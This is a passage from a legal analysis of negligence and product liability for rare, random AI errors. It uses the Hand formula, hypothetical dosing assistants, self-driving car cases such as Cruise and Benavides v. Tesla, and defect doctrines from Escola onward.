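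The claim that developers choose unpredictability is stronger for some decisions than for others. A decision tree cannot write a discharge letter, so for many products the alternative to an unpredictable system is no system. Developers have more freedom over whether a system flags doubtful outputs and how long they test it before release, so it is fairer to say they chose the unpredictability when they neglect those things.

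Abungu also discusses an objection by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. Making someone pay for a truly unforeseeable harm will not lead them to take more precautions, since they had no idea what to guard against. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, and replies that the reform would still help victims get a hearing and might push developers towards more transparent models. For random errors, a better reply is that a developer that knows its system makes ten errors per million uses can work on reducing that rate, even if it cannot predict where the errors will occur. The objection applies mainly to harms that nobody had imagined.

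The reform does not settle the question of breach, which Abungu deliberately leaves unchanged. The heart patient's family would get their case past the judge, but would then have to convince a jury that the developer had been careless.

### Knowing about a risk and knowing what to do about it

Yao accepts that broad foreseeability can establish a duty, but points out that it does not settle how to divide fault among a developer, a user and others who all contributed to the harm. Before fault can be divided, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take, unless the court lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. A developer can therefore admit that it owed a duty and knew its model would make mistakes, and still win because nobody can name such a precaution.

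In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the Georgia court hearing *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and because Riehl had not believed the story. Walters argued, in effect, that OpenAI was negligent because it ran a system that it knew could produce such falsehoods. The court decided that knowing about a general tendency to err was not enough without evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and Walters had none.

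Warnings will not always protect a company this well. The Sipekne'katik First Nation did believe what it read about MacIsaac, so he lost work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about a discount. Lior recounts that the airline had argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Herbosch cites the decision to show that a firm using a chatbot to inform people must guard against negligent misrepresentation. The case was easier than Walters's in one respect, because an airline knows its own discount policy and can check what its chatbot tells people about it.

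California has since passed a law, AB 316, against arguments like Air Canada's. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. As Yao notes, the law does not determine how developers and users should share responsibility.

Yao tries to supply the missing precautions. Developers would have to build agents that ask for confirmation before risky actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable logs. A court could then look for these features without judging the model's inner workings. Yao applies the rule on uncertainty to *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed invented judicial opinions. The developer may be liable if its system presents made-up cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, but if the system labels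 them as unverified and the lawyers file them anyway, the lawyers are mainly to blame.

Some of these precautions work better than others against random errors. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models' stated confidence was little use for spotting failures. Displaying such a number gives users nothing to act on, and could shift the blame to people who ignored a meaningless warning. Asking for confirmation works better because the agent only has to detect that an action is expensive or hard to undo, not that it is a mistake. That would have been enough to stop the sponsorship in Davos.

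### The Hand formula and the two dosing assistants

To decide which precautions a reasonable person would take, American courts can use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. This is the demolition contractor's calculation again, except that a court now makes it after the accident. Strictly speaking, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. Herbosch applies the formula to AI and concludes that relying on a system may be acceptable if more training or oversight would cost too much for the benefit it brings.

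The two dosing assistants give different results. Only System B flags its risky uses. As before, each harmful error costs $500,000, and a pharmacist's $20 check catches it.

| Use | Chance of a harmful error | Expected harm | Cost of a check | Is it negligent to skip the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, any use | 10 in 1,000,000 | $5 | $20 | No |
| System B, flagged use | 27 in 10,000 | $1,350 | $20 | Yes |
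| System B, other use | 3 in 990,000 | about $1.50 | $20 | No |

Because A's errors are random, a hospital that uses A without checking anything has taken reasonable care, and its ten injured patients have no claim against it. A hospital that ignores B's flags is negligent towards 27 patients, because it has to act on errors it can predict in individual cases.

This gives hospitals a financial incentive to prefer A, even though B has a lower total cost. With A, the hospital pays nothing and patients bear $5 million of harm a year. With B, it must spend $200,000 on checks, after which it owes nothing for the three remaining errors, and patients bear $1.5 million.

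A court could correct this by treating the purchase of A as the careless act. Herbosch says that a user shows more diligence by choosing a system that is easier to oversee. Buying A is also careless under the formula, because B costs the hospital only $200,000 more and prevents $3.5 million of harm. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that could have built B but built A. But the patient would need evidence of how often each system fails, and would have to show that the defendant knew or should have known those rates. Because the errors are so rare, collecting evidence of the rates takes hundreds of thousands of trials.

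A hospital can still be negligent when an error is random, because the formula excuses it only from precautions that cost more than the harm they would be expected to prevent. If each of A's errors cost more than $2 million, the expected harm per use would exceed $20 and the hospital would have to check every use. If a second program could review each dose for 50 cents and catch one error in five, it would prevent $1 of expected harm per use, and the hospital would be negligent not to use it.

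### When most warnings are false alarms

B's flags are valuable on average, but they would not seem so to the pharmacists, because only about one flagged recommendation in 370 is wrong. Selbst notes that when medical software warns too often, doctors tend to ignore the alerts or switch them off, and the software records that they did. The law could require unusual attentiveness, which would discourage people from using such systems, or it could accept ordinary human limits, which would leave more victims without compensation. Herbosch suggests relaxing the standard slightly for people who supervise repetitive work. The formula supports a stricter standard for the pharmacists, because with $1,350 at stake on each flagged use, a $20 check would be worth its cost even if it caught only 2% of the errors.

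Jurors may see this differently. In a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues had American adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had spotted the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. People were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when both had missed it. Telling them the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Participants read short descriptions online, without the evidence or deliberation of a real trial, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

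The first result fits the Hand formula, because a warning makes the harm easier to avoid. The effect of the error rate is harder to reconcile with the formula. A jury told that 99.7% of B's flags were false alarms might well forgive a pharmacist for ignoring one, even though the expected harm was more than 67 times the cost of checking.

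## One error or the whole record: what a court judges

A pharmacist who ignores one of System B's flags may have checked every other flag that year, but if the patient sues, the court will mostly consider the one dose that did harm. A developer sued over a single wrong dose would prefer to present evidence about the system's million other doses, and negligence law may well allow it to. The verdict can therefore depend on how much of the defendant's record the court examines.

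### Lapses that nobody can avoid

Small failures of care are very common. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, quotes an old estimate that a driver makes about 20 decisions a mile and one error every two miles. Drivers have a collision about once every 61,000 miles, so they make about 30,000 errors for every collision.

Grady's explanation is that consistency itself takes a lot of effort. Under the Hand formula, an airline might have to inspect a cargo door once before every take-off, but not twice, because a second inspection would not be worth its cost. A court then expects the inspector to do the required check every time, although even a reasonable person will forget once or twice in a career. Grady calls such a slip a compliance error. The inspector's employer has to pay for slips that no sensible amount of effort would have prevented, so the negligence rule contains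 what Grady and others call a "pocket of strict liability".

In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), an employee had to brake each roller-coaster car before a curve. He failed to brake one, and it left the track. The court regarded that failure as negligence in itself. But in *Myers v. Beem* (1985), a lawyer forgot to file a client's claim before the deadline and admitted that he had "screwed up". The jury still found for him, and the appeals court let the verdict stand because the law does not require lawyers to be infallible.

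Grady thinks the roller-coaster case reflects the usual rule, and knows of no driver who ran a red light and escaped liability by calling it an innocent mistake. But courts excuse drivers who sneeze or faint, and they are more lenient in emergencies that someone else created.

Courts are this strict for a practical reason. A driver who looks out for pedestrians as often as anyone could expect will eventually miss one, and so will a driver who seldom looks. The two misses look the same in court. To tell them apart, a judge would have to hear friends and colleagues testify about the driver's habits. That testimony would take time to hear and be easy to slant, so it is simpler to hold both drivers liable.

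### Care taken before the act

*Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2014) proposes a way to spare people from liability when they lapse despite being careful. In its main example, a motorist without cruise control drives from San Francisco to Los Angeles on a road with a limit of 70 miles per hour. He aims for 65, but his speed varies, and near the end of the trip he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70.

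A driver's speed is a first-order precaution, meaning an act that directly affects the chance of an accident. Second-order precautions make first-order lapses rarer or less serious. They include sleeping well the night before, checking the speedometer and aiming for 65 rather than 70.

Cooter and Porat write x₁ for first-order and x₂ for second-order precaution. The driver chooses x₂, but x₁ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on x₂. A lapse is a draw below the legal standard, x₁*. Under the usual negligence rule, the driver is liable for harm that such a draw causes. Under the proposed defence, he would escape liability if

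x₁ < x₁* but x₂ ≥ x₂*

where x₂* is the reasonable level of second-order care. The driver would have to prove that he had met it.

The present rule can in principle produce too much second-order care or too little. Cooter and Porat expect too much under reasonable assumptions, because a driver's costs jump when his care falls below the standard, and he will take too much care to avoid that jump. Grady doubts that the jump exists. A court should also ask whether the lapse caused the accident. For example, a motorist who drove slightly too fast in a school zone is not liable for hitting a child he could not have avoided even at ten miles per hour.

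Their argument about evidence is more persuasive. A driver gains nothing today from recording how carefully he prepared, since careful preparation will not excuse him in court. The defence would give him a reason to install a recorder, and a surgeon a reason to document the preparations for an operation. The defendant must carry the burden of proof. If victims had to prove poor preparation, a defendant who kept no records would win, and would have little reason to prepare well either.

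Causation remains hard to prove. Suppose poor preparation raises the chance of a harmful lapse from 3% to 4%. When an accident happens, the odds are three to one that it would have happened anyway, so the victim will lose if they have to show that better preparation would probably have prevented it. A court could presume that the poor preparation caused the accident, or award the victim a quarter of the damages. A patient would face the same problem in suing a developer that skipped a round of testing and so let its AI's error rate rise from 3 to 4 in 100,000.

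The defence also would not suit every activity. Cooter and Porat favour it for medicine, because doctors do more good than they are paid for and liability for unavoidable lapses may discourage them. But drivers impose risks on other people, and relieving them of liability would lead to more driving.

### One surgeon and one machine

In *Accidents and Aggregates*, Fennell discusses an example from a law textbook. A surgeon leaves a sponge inside one patient in a million, and a machine that counts sponges fails equally often. The surgeon will almost certainly look negligent, because another glance would have taken a few seconds. The machine's owner can argue that a machine with a lower failure rate would have cost too much.

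Someone could also have caught the machine's mistake with a glance, but only if the hospital had paid that person to watch all million operations. Courts assume that the surgeon could have been a little more attentive at the moment it mattered, though Fennell notes that this may be unrealistic. A court also sees only one moment of the surgeon's work and cannot tell whether it is typical, whereas it can see the record of a machine with a known error rate.

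An AI system's output corresponds to a first-order act, such as writing a dose in a discharge letter. Training the model, testing it, monitoring it in use and deciding when its output should go to a human for review are second-order care. The developer cannot concentrate harder on one letter out of a million, so a negligence claim against it has to be about the second-order care. In practice, the developer already has the defence that Cooter and Porat want to give to people.

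This difference can push firms towards the more dangerous option. Cooter and Porat compare two precautions against accidents that would otherwise cost 500. The accidents that remain come from human lapses under the first precaution and are nobody's fault under the second.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total cost to society | Cost to the injurer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
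| A, remaining harm from lapses | 100 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| B, remaining harm nobody's fault | 120 | 350 | 470 | 120 |

A is better for society, but the injurer will choose B. For example, a city might replace a police officer who directs traffic with a less effective traffic light, because courts excuse the failures of a well-maintained light more readily than those of a distracted officer. A hospital could have the same reason to let a model write its discharge letters, even if the model got more doses wrong than doctors do. A court could hold that adopting the worse system was itself negligent, but Fennell observes that courts rarely question a choice between accepted methods.

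Cooter and Porat would remove the distortion by judging people more as courts now judge machines, by their preparation. Fennell would do the opposite and make whoever uses an automated process strictly liable for each of its failures. That avoids any inquiry into people's habits. It also keeps a useful side effect of the present rule: someone who drives twice as far will lapse about twice as often and can expect to pay twice as much. If courts excused rare lapses, a long record of driving might help the defendant, although the extra miles exposed more people to danger.

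Critics reply that holding machines to strict liability and people to negligence would discourage automation, even where machines are safer. Fennell calls this a comparison of apples to orchards. If courts already hold people liable for every slip, holding machines liable for every failure treats the two alike.

That answer depends on which work the machine takes over. Cooter and Porat find that courts are much more forgiving when doctors make a poor decision than when they carry out a good one badly. Of 191,082 American malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005, they classify roughly 80% as complaints about execution. Writing the wrong dose in a letter is a failure of execution, so strict liability would hold the model to about the same standard as a doctor. A diagnostic tool replaces judgment, so strict liability would treat its mistakes more harshly than the law treats a doctor's errors of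 judgment.

Courts also have to decide how much of a precaution to consider at once. In another of Fennell's examples, a cricket club has no fence, and a ball flying at a height of seven feet ten inches hits a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the club looks negligent. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and saved $1,100, while the last two would have cost $200 and saved only $100. A reasonable club would have built a six-foot fence, and the ball would have cleared it. On this view, the club was careless, but its carelessness did not cause the injury.

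Random errors are like that ball. A developer that releases a model without testing it is careless, but reasonable testing might have found only the common failures and missed the one that harmed this patient. The developer could then escape liability for the errors that are hardest to find. Fennell rejects this result for the cricket club and would have the court consider the fence as a whole. The same approach to AI would let the patient rely on the missing tests without proving that they would have caught this error.

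### When the accident speaks for itself

Victims who cannot say what the defendant did wrong can sometimes rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence, a rule that lawyers call res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), the court applied it when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by who had no evidence of how it happened. In American product cases, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not result solely from other causes. Defendants can still try to show that they were careful.

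Grady uses two disappearances in good weather to explain when courts infer carelessness from an accident. Courts allowed the inference in a 1951 case about an airliner that vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle, but not in a 1965 case about a crab boat that sank. An airliner's safety equipment prevents most accidents that are nobody's fault, but it works only if people keep inspecting, calibrating and watching it, which gives them many chances to make mistakes. Crab boats had simpler equipment and more ways to sink without anyone being careless. The inference is therefore strong where careless accidents are common compared with unavoidable ones.

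Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, wants courts to use the rule for robots. In San Francisco in December 2017, a self-driving car made by Cruise, which General Motors owned, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour. It then moved back into its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey believes this was the first time anyone had made that accusation in an American court.

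Many legal scholars feared that victims like Nilsson would have to find a mistake among millions of lines of code. Casey replies that a self-driving car records its surroundings in detail, so investigators can reconstruct a crash and judge how the car drove without reading its software. Courts have long judged other machines this way, including cars that accelerated without warning. California recorded 86 crashes involving vehicles in autonomous mode between 2014 and September 2018, and by Casey's count the automated system was at fault in two.

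The logs are useful because people know roughly what a competent driver would have done. Many of the California crashes were also easy to judge because a human driver had rear-ended a cautious self-driving car. Logs would help much less with a wrong dose in a discharge letter, where they would record only that the model picked an unlikely digit.

Another difficulty is that products can make occasional errors even when their developers take full care. Suppose ten developers sell medical software, and hospitals use each product a million times a year. Eight developers take due care, and their products make 10 harmful errors each. The other two are careless, and their products make 30 each. Of the 140 errors a year, 60 come from the careless developers' products. But those two products would have made 20 errors even with due care, so carelessness explains only 40 of the 140, or 29%. A court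 that inferred from an error alone that carelessness had caused it would be wrong about seven times in ten.

The inference of negligence is stronger when careful developers almost never make that kind of error. If a car drives through a closed barrier in daylight, a court could reasonably ask its maker to explain. Applying res ipsa loquitur to random errors that even well-tested systems make would in effect impose strict liability unless the developer could prove that it had taken care. That might still be worthwhile, because it would give developers the same reason to keep testing records as Cooter and Porat's proposed defence would.

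### Judging the whole fleet

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 that courts should judge self-driving cars on their fleet's results rather than on the individual crash. All the cars in a fleet run the same operating system, so in effect one driver is at the wheel of every car. According to NYU Law's summary of the test, a manufacturer may avoid liability if fleet data show that its vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

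The proposal would protect the manufacturer only in crashes where the system worked as its designers intended and still drove badly. The manufacturer would still be liable if the hardware failed, a programming error made the system malfunction or a hacker took control. The data must come from testing before the cars go on sale, and the manufacturer must warn buyers of the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them what the car costs to insure.

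Casey agrees that courts can judge a car without studying its code, but sees no reason why "twice as safe" should be enough. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and under this rule a manufacturer that halved that number would have no further reason to improve. Casey also objects to using human drivers as the permanent standard. By one estimate, horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916 killed nearly seven times as many people per vehicle as cars did in 1997, so a standard based on horse-drawn vehicles would have excused carmakers long ago. Once self-driving cars are common, a victim could more sensibly compare one fleet with another.

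Proving that a fleet is twice as safe before it goes on sale is also very hard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To show with the same confidence that the fleet caused at most half as many deaths, the cars would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death, which would take 25 years.

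Injuries are much more frequent, at about 77 per 100 million miles in the same study, so a fleet could show that it was no worse on injuries by driving about 4 million miles without causing one. A court applying Geistfeld's test would probably have to settle for evidence on minor crashes and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

Real fleets have since driven far enough to provide such evidence. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, published a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a person at the wheel. They compared liability claims, which other people bring when they hold the insured driver responsible, with those against human drivers in the same areas. The human figures came from more than 500,000 claims over some 200 billion miles.

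| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Liability claims are better evidence here than a count of crashes, because they leave out most cases in which somebody else hit a blameless Waymo car. But the two injury claims were still open when the study appeared, and Waymo employees helped write it. The study also provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths over 25.3 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would probably have caused none.

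By June 2025, Waymo's cars had covered about 96 million miles without a driver. The company's data showed 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The injury record is far better than Geistfeld's test requires. For deaths, 96 million miles is about a third of the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation.

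### A crash that no average would excuse

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her too, and stopped on top of her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would normally have got out to look.

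Cruise's record looked good at the time. Days earlier, it had reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, although a million miles is too short a distance to learn much about severe injuries.

Suppose a court had applied a fleet standard and accepted those figures. The first impact was probably unavoidable, and the woman's claim for it would have been against the driver who hit her and fled. Her claim for the dragging would have depended on whether it counted as a malfunction. If a programming error had made the car depart from its design, Cruise would have been liable under Geistfeld's scheme. If the car had done what its designers intended after a collision but had misjudged the kind of collision, the fleet's record could have defeated her claim. It is often unclear which description is right when software learns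 from data.

She did not have to face that argument because Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. In Britain, where a self-driving vehicle's insurer pays the victim first, she would not have needed to prove a malfunction.

A court that judged only the crash would easily reach the opposite result. A driver who moves off with a person under the car is careless by any ordinary standard, and an excellent record would be no defence. Under the American tests for a defective product, the court would judge the car's design instead, but a plaintiff could still point to a specific alternative, such as a rule that a car must stay where it is after hitting a pedestrian.

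The fleet standard also gives developers little reason to find out where their systems fail. Under it, ten crashes in situations an engineer could identify count the same as ten random crashes. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. It is possible to predict where such a failure will occur, yet it barely affects an average based on injuries if no child happens to be crossing. Waymo fixed the software under pressure from the school district and federal regulators. A liability rule based only on the fleet's average would have given it little reason to do so.

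A court could avoid this by using the fleet's record as evidence of second-order care without treating it as a complete defence. The developer would also have to show that it had looked for situations where its cars fail and had dealt with those it found. Cruise might then have had to explain why its cars could pull over after a collision without first checking for a person underneath.

### Benavides v. Tesla

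The best-known American verdict so far concerned a system that shares the driving with a person. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who was standing with her.

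Cooter and Porat would allow the defence of a lapse to a driver whose foot slips, but not to one who reaches for a cassette on the floor, so it would not excuse McGee's conduct. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, especially because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure they were watching, and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do.

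Those are complaints about second-order care. Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop paying attention, even if it could not tell which drivers would do so at this junction. Tesla could not have answered the complaints with an average for all its cars, because that average would have combined driving on motorways, for which Autopilot was designed, with driving on roads like this one. Geistfeld's test would not have applied anyway, because it is for cars that drive without human supervision.

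The crash also supports Casey's point about logs, though detailed records help only if victims can get hold of them. Tesla said it did not have important data from the moments before the collision, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. AI Standard of Care's *Autonomous Vehicle AI Liability* describes the result as a $329 million verdict against Tesla, but that figure includes McGee's share. The jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Tesla owed about $43 million of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial,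 so Tesla's appeal would go to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

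## Defect: is a rare wrong output a fault in the product?

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* considered product liability claims that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. A defect is hard to prove when an AI error is random, because the developer may have built the system exactly as intended, and it gives thousands of other people the right answer.

### The exploding bottle

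A rare, unpredictable accident did much to shape American law on defective products. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth exploded and cut through nerves, blood vessels and muscles in her hand. Another employee threw the pieces away, so no expert could examine them. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, according to Geistfeld's essay *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*. A jury then awarded her $2,900.

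The California Supreme Court's majority in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) upheld the award by inferring negligence from the bottle's explosion. The glassmaker tested about one new bottle in 600 at roughly nine times the normal pressure, and its engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. The bottler did not repeat these tests on used bottles before refilling them. The judges could not tell whether excess gas or flawed glass had caused the explosion, but they thought a careful bottler would ordinarily have prevented either.

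Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted the court to adopt strict liability openly. The bottler had presented evidence of considerable care, and Traynor thought that a jury free to disregard it was in effect already imposing liability without negligence. He argued that manufacturers, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. They can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, whereas a single injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it. He wrote that however "haphazardly" the injuries strike, the risk is constant, so protection should be constant too. Traynor wrote the court's opinion adopting strict liability for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963.

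His argument suits random errors well, because the manufacturer needs to forecast only how many bottles will burst. If the model writes a wrong dose in one discharge letter out of 10,000, and each wrong dose causes $20,000 of harm on average, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to pay $2 a letter, which it could add to the price. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld 1997) shows that a seller in this position has a reason to spend the right amount on safety, just as the demolition contractor does under strict liability. Geistfeld is less convinced by the insurance half of Traynor's argument, because making sellers pay probably raises the average cost of compensating an injury.

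### What a claimant has to prove

American courts require a defect before they hold a manufacturer liable for an injury, because otherwise knife makers would have to pay for every cut finger. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law judges often follow, divided defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings in its 1998 restatement. Some states also let claimants rely on what consumers expect, and most let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, under what is called the malfunction doctrine.

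| Claim | What a patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to prove, besides injury and causation |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This unit departed from the design that the developer intended |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
| Consumer expectations | The system was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Malfunction doctrine | Such failures ordinarily result from a defect, and other causes do not fully explain this one |
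| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk |

Only manufacturing defects attract strict liability in the full sense. A court can compare a cracked bottle with sound ones from the same factory, so it does not have to decide how good a bottle ought to be. It cannot do this for a design, because every unit is alike and a ruling against one applies to all of them. Courts therefore weigh the design's risks against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer, much as they do under the Hand formula. The economist Luigi Franzoni has defended treating the two kinds of defect differently, based on who can best bear uncertain risks.

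### A wrong letter as a manufacturing defect

Every copy of the letter-writing model is identical, and 9,999 of every 10,000 letters it writes contain the right dose. If the unit judged for defects is the copy, the hospital received exactly what the developer designed. If the unit is the individual letter, the wrong one resembles Escola's bottle, which came off the same production line as the others but differed from them in a way nobody intended.

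*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a defective product as one with a flaw, usually unintended, that makes it depart from the producer's own specifications or from general safety requirements. On that description, the patient would obtain the developer's specification and show that the dose in a letter was supposed to match the prescription. The patient would not have to explain why the model produced the wrong digit, or name a better model.

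The developer would reply that it designed the model to choose words partly at random, so the wrong digit came from a sound copy working as intended. It might add that its specification allows one wrong dose in 10,000 letters. This second reply is weak, because a bottler also expects some bottles to burst and is still strictly liable when they do.

A better objection is that the theory would make liability depend on a technical detail. The developer could set the model to always choose the most likely word. Every copy would then produce the same letter from the same patient record, so a wrong dose would become a question of design, although patients might be no safer. The theory also works only where there is a fixed right answer, such as a dose copied from a prescription. A developer cannot specify in advance what a diagnostic tool should conclude about each patient.

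### Looking for a better design

Treating the wrong dose as a design defect avoids these problems, because the random choice of words is part of the design. Kim (2023) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that people who call AI autonomous and unpredictable tend to overlook how much humans can still control, and so may fail to hold anyone responsible. Somebody chose the training data, the amount of randomness and the checks on the output, and a patient can criticise each of those choices.

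The patient then has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect this burden to be huge for complex AI systems, and in some cases unfeasible. Models learn statistical patterns in data and can fail when conditions change, as image-recognition systems do under new lighting. Even an expert with access to the documentation, training data and logs may struggle to trace a bad result to a single engineering decision.

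The patient can propose a change to the software around the neural network as the alternative design. Designing a better network would be hopeless for the patient, and retraining a large model is expensive and may remove some errors while adding others. Suppose a simple program could compare the dose in each letter with the prescription for five cents a letter and catch nine wrong doses in ten. If the expected harm is $2 per letter, the check would prevent $1.80 of it. Leaving out the check would be hard to justify, and the patient could argue that it would probably have caught this error.

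If the patient does rely on a different model, the expert has to compare the two models' error rates. Showing the jury one correct letter that the other model wrote from the patient's records would prove very little, because the original model would almost certainly write a correct letter on a second attempt too. By the rule of three, the other model would have to write about 60,000 letters without a wrong dose to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most one in 20,000, half the original's.

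A patient who succeeds under this test has shown that the developer left out a precaution worth its cost, which is roughly what a negligence claim would require. Strict liability for design defects is therefore much less strict than its name implies, and it leaves a patient without compensation if the developer already used the best available design.

### Expectations and malfunctions

The consumer expectations test does not require the claimant to show an alternative design. In California, a claimant can use it where people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. Patients do not expect a hospital letter to list ten times the right dose, so the test seems to favour the patient.

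However, people rarely have expectations about failure rates. Geistfeld points out that if a product's risk of injury doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, consumers could take a very long time to notice. A jury can say that a certain kind of failure is shocking, but it cannot tell from ordinary experience whether one failure in 10,000 is too many. The test also becomes less useful to victims as people learn that AI systems make mistakes and come to expect less of them.

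The malfunction doctrine would help a patient who cannot explain the error. The majority in *Escola* reasoned in much the same way before it turned to negligence. It inferred that the bottle was defective because sound bottles do not ordinarily explode if people handle them carefully, and witnesses had seen that Escola did not knock hers against anything. The patient could similarly use the hospital's records to show that the model received the right prescription and that nobody edited the letter afterwards.

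But the doctrine is designed for cases where something has evidently gone wrong inside the product and nobody can say what. With the discharge letter, the log may show the cause, which is that a sound copy of the model drew an unlikely digit. As with the inference of negligence, the developer can argue that even the best models do this occasionally. Whether the court infers a defect depends on whether it thinks a sound model ever writes a wrong dose.

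### Warning that a system may be wrong

A manufacturer must also warn people about foreseeable risks if a reasonable warning would reduce them. A developer cannot say which letter will contain a random error, so it can only give a general warning, such as the notice under many chatbots' answers that the chatbot can make mistakes.

The value of a general notice depends on what the reader can do in response. Suppose a nurse could check the dose in each letter against the patient's chart for $1. A hospital that knew the expected harm was $2 per letter would have good reason to require the check. A notice that said how often doses are wrong would therefore prevent more injuries than one that said only that the system may err, because the hospital would know what to check. With the dosing assistant System A, even a precise notice would change little, because checks cost more than the harm they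 prevent.

Users may also stop noticing the risk of an error, as a doctor might after reading 5,000 correct letters. Geistfeld reports an argument by the legal scholar Howard Latin that people overestimate the risks someone points out to them but forget most product risks after ordinary safe use.

A general notice probably satisfies the duty to warn if the developer has nothing more specific to disclose. It should not defeat a design claim, because American courts generally expect a manufacturer to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of just warning about the danger. The notice also does not reach most of the people at risk. Drug makers in the United States can usually meet their duty by warning the doctor, and a court might similarly let an AI developer warn only the hospital, although the patient never sees the notice.

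The duty to warn grows with the developer's knowledge. Once testing shows that the model confuses two similarly named drugs, a developer that still warns only that the system may err is withholding information its users could act on. A developer that never ran the test can defend the general warning more easily, unless the patient shows that it should have run the test.

### AI software in American courts

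These claims are available only if the AI system is a product. Software makers have long argued that they provide a service, which would mean most victims could sue only for negligence. The best-known ruling against them came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the app's maker asked the court to dismiss her design claim, arguing in part that software is not a tangible good. A federal judge in Florida denied the request on May 21, 2025.

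The judge treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the harm to its design, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain. Her ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not find the app defective. In July 2025 she declined to allow an immediate appeal. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects the ruling to earlier litigation over social media addiction, in which platforms had also argued that they were services. In both, the courts considered how the alleged defect worked rather than whether the software was tangible.

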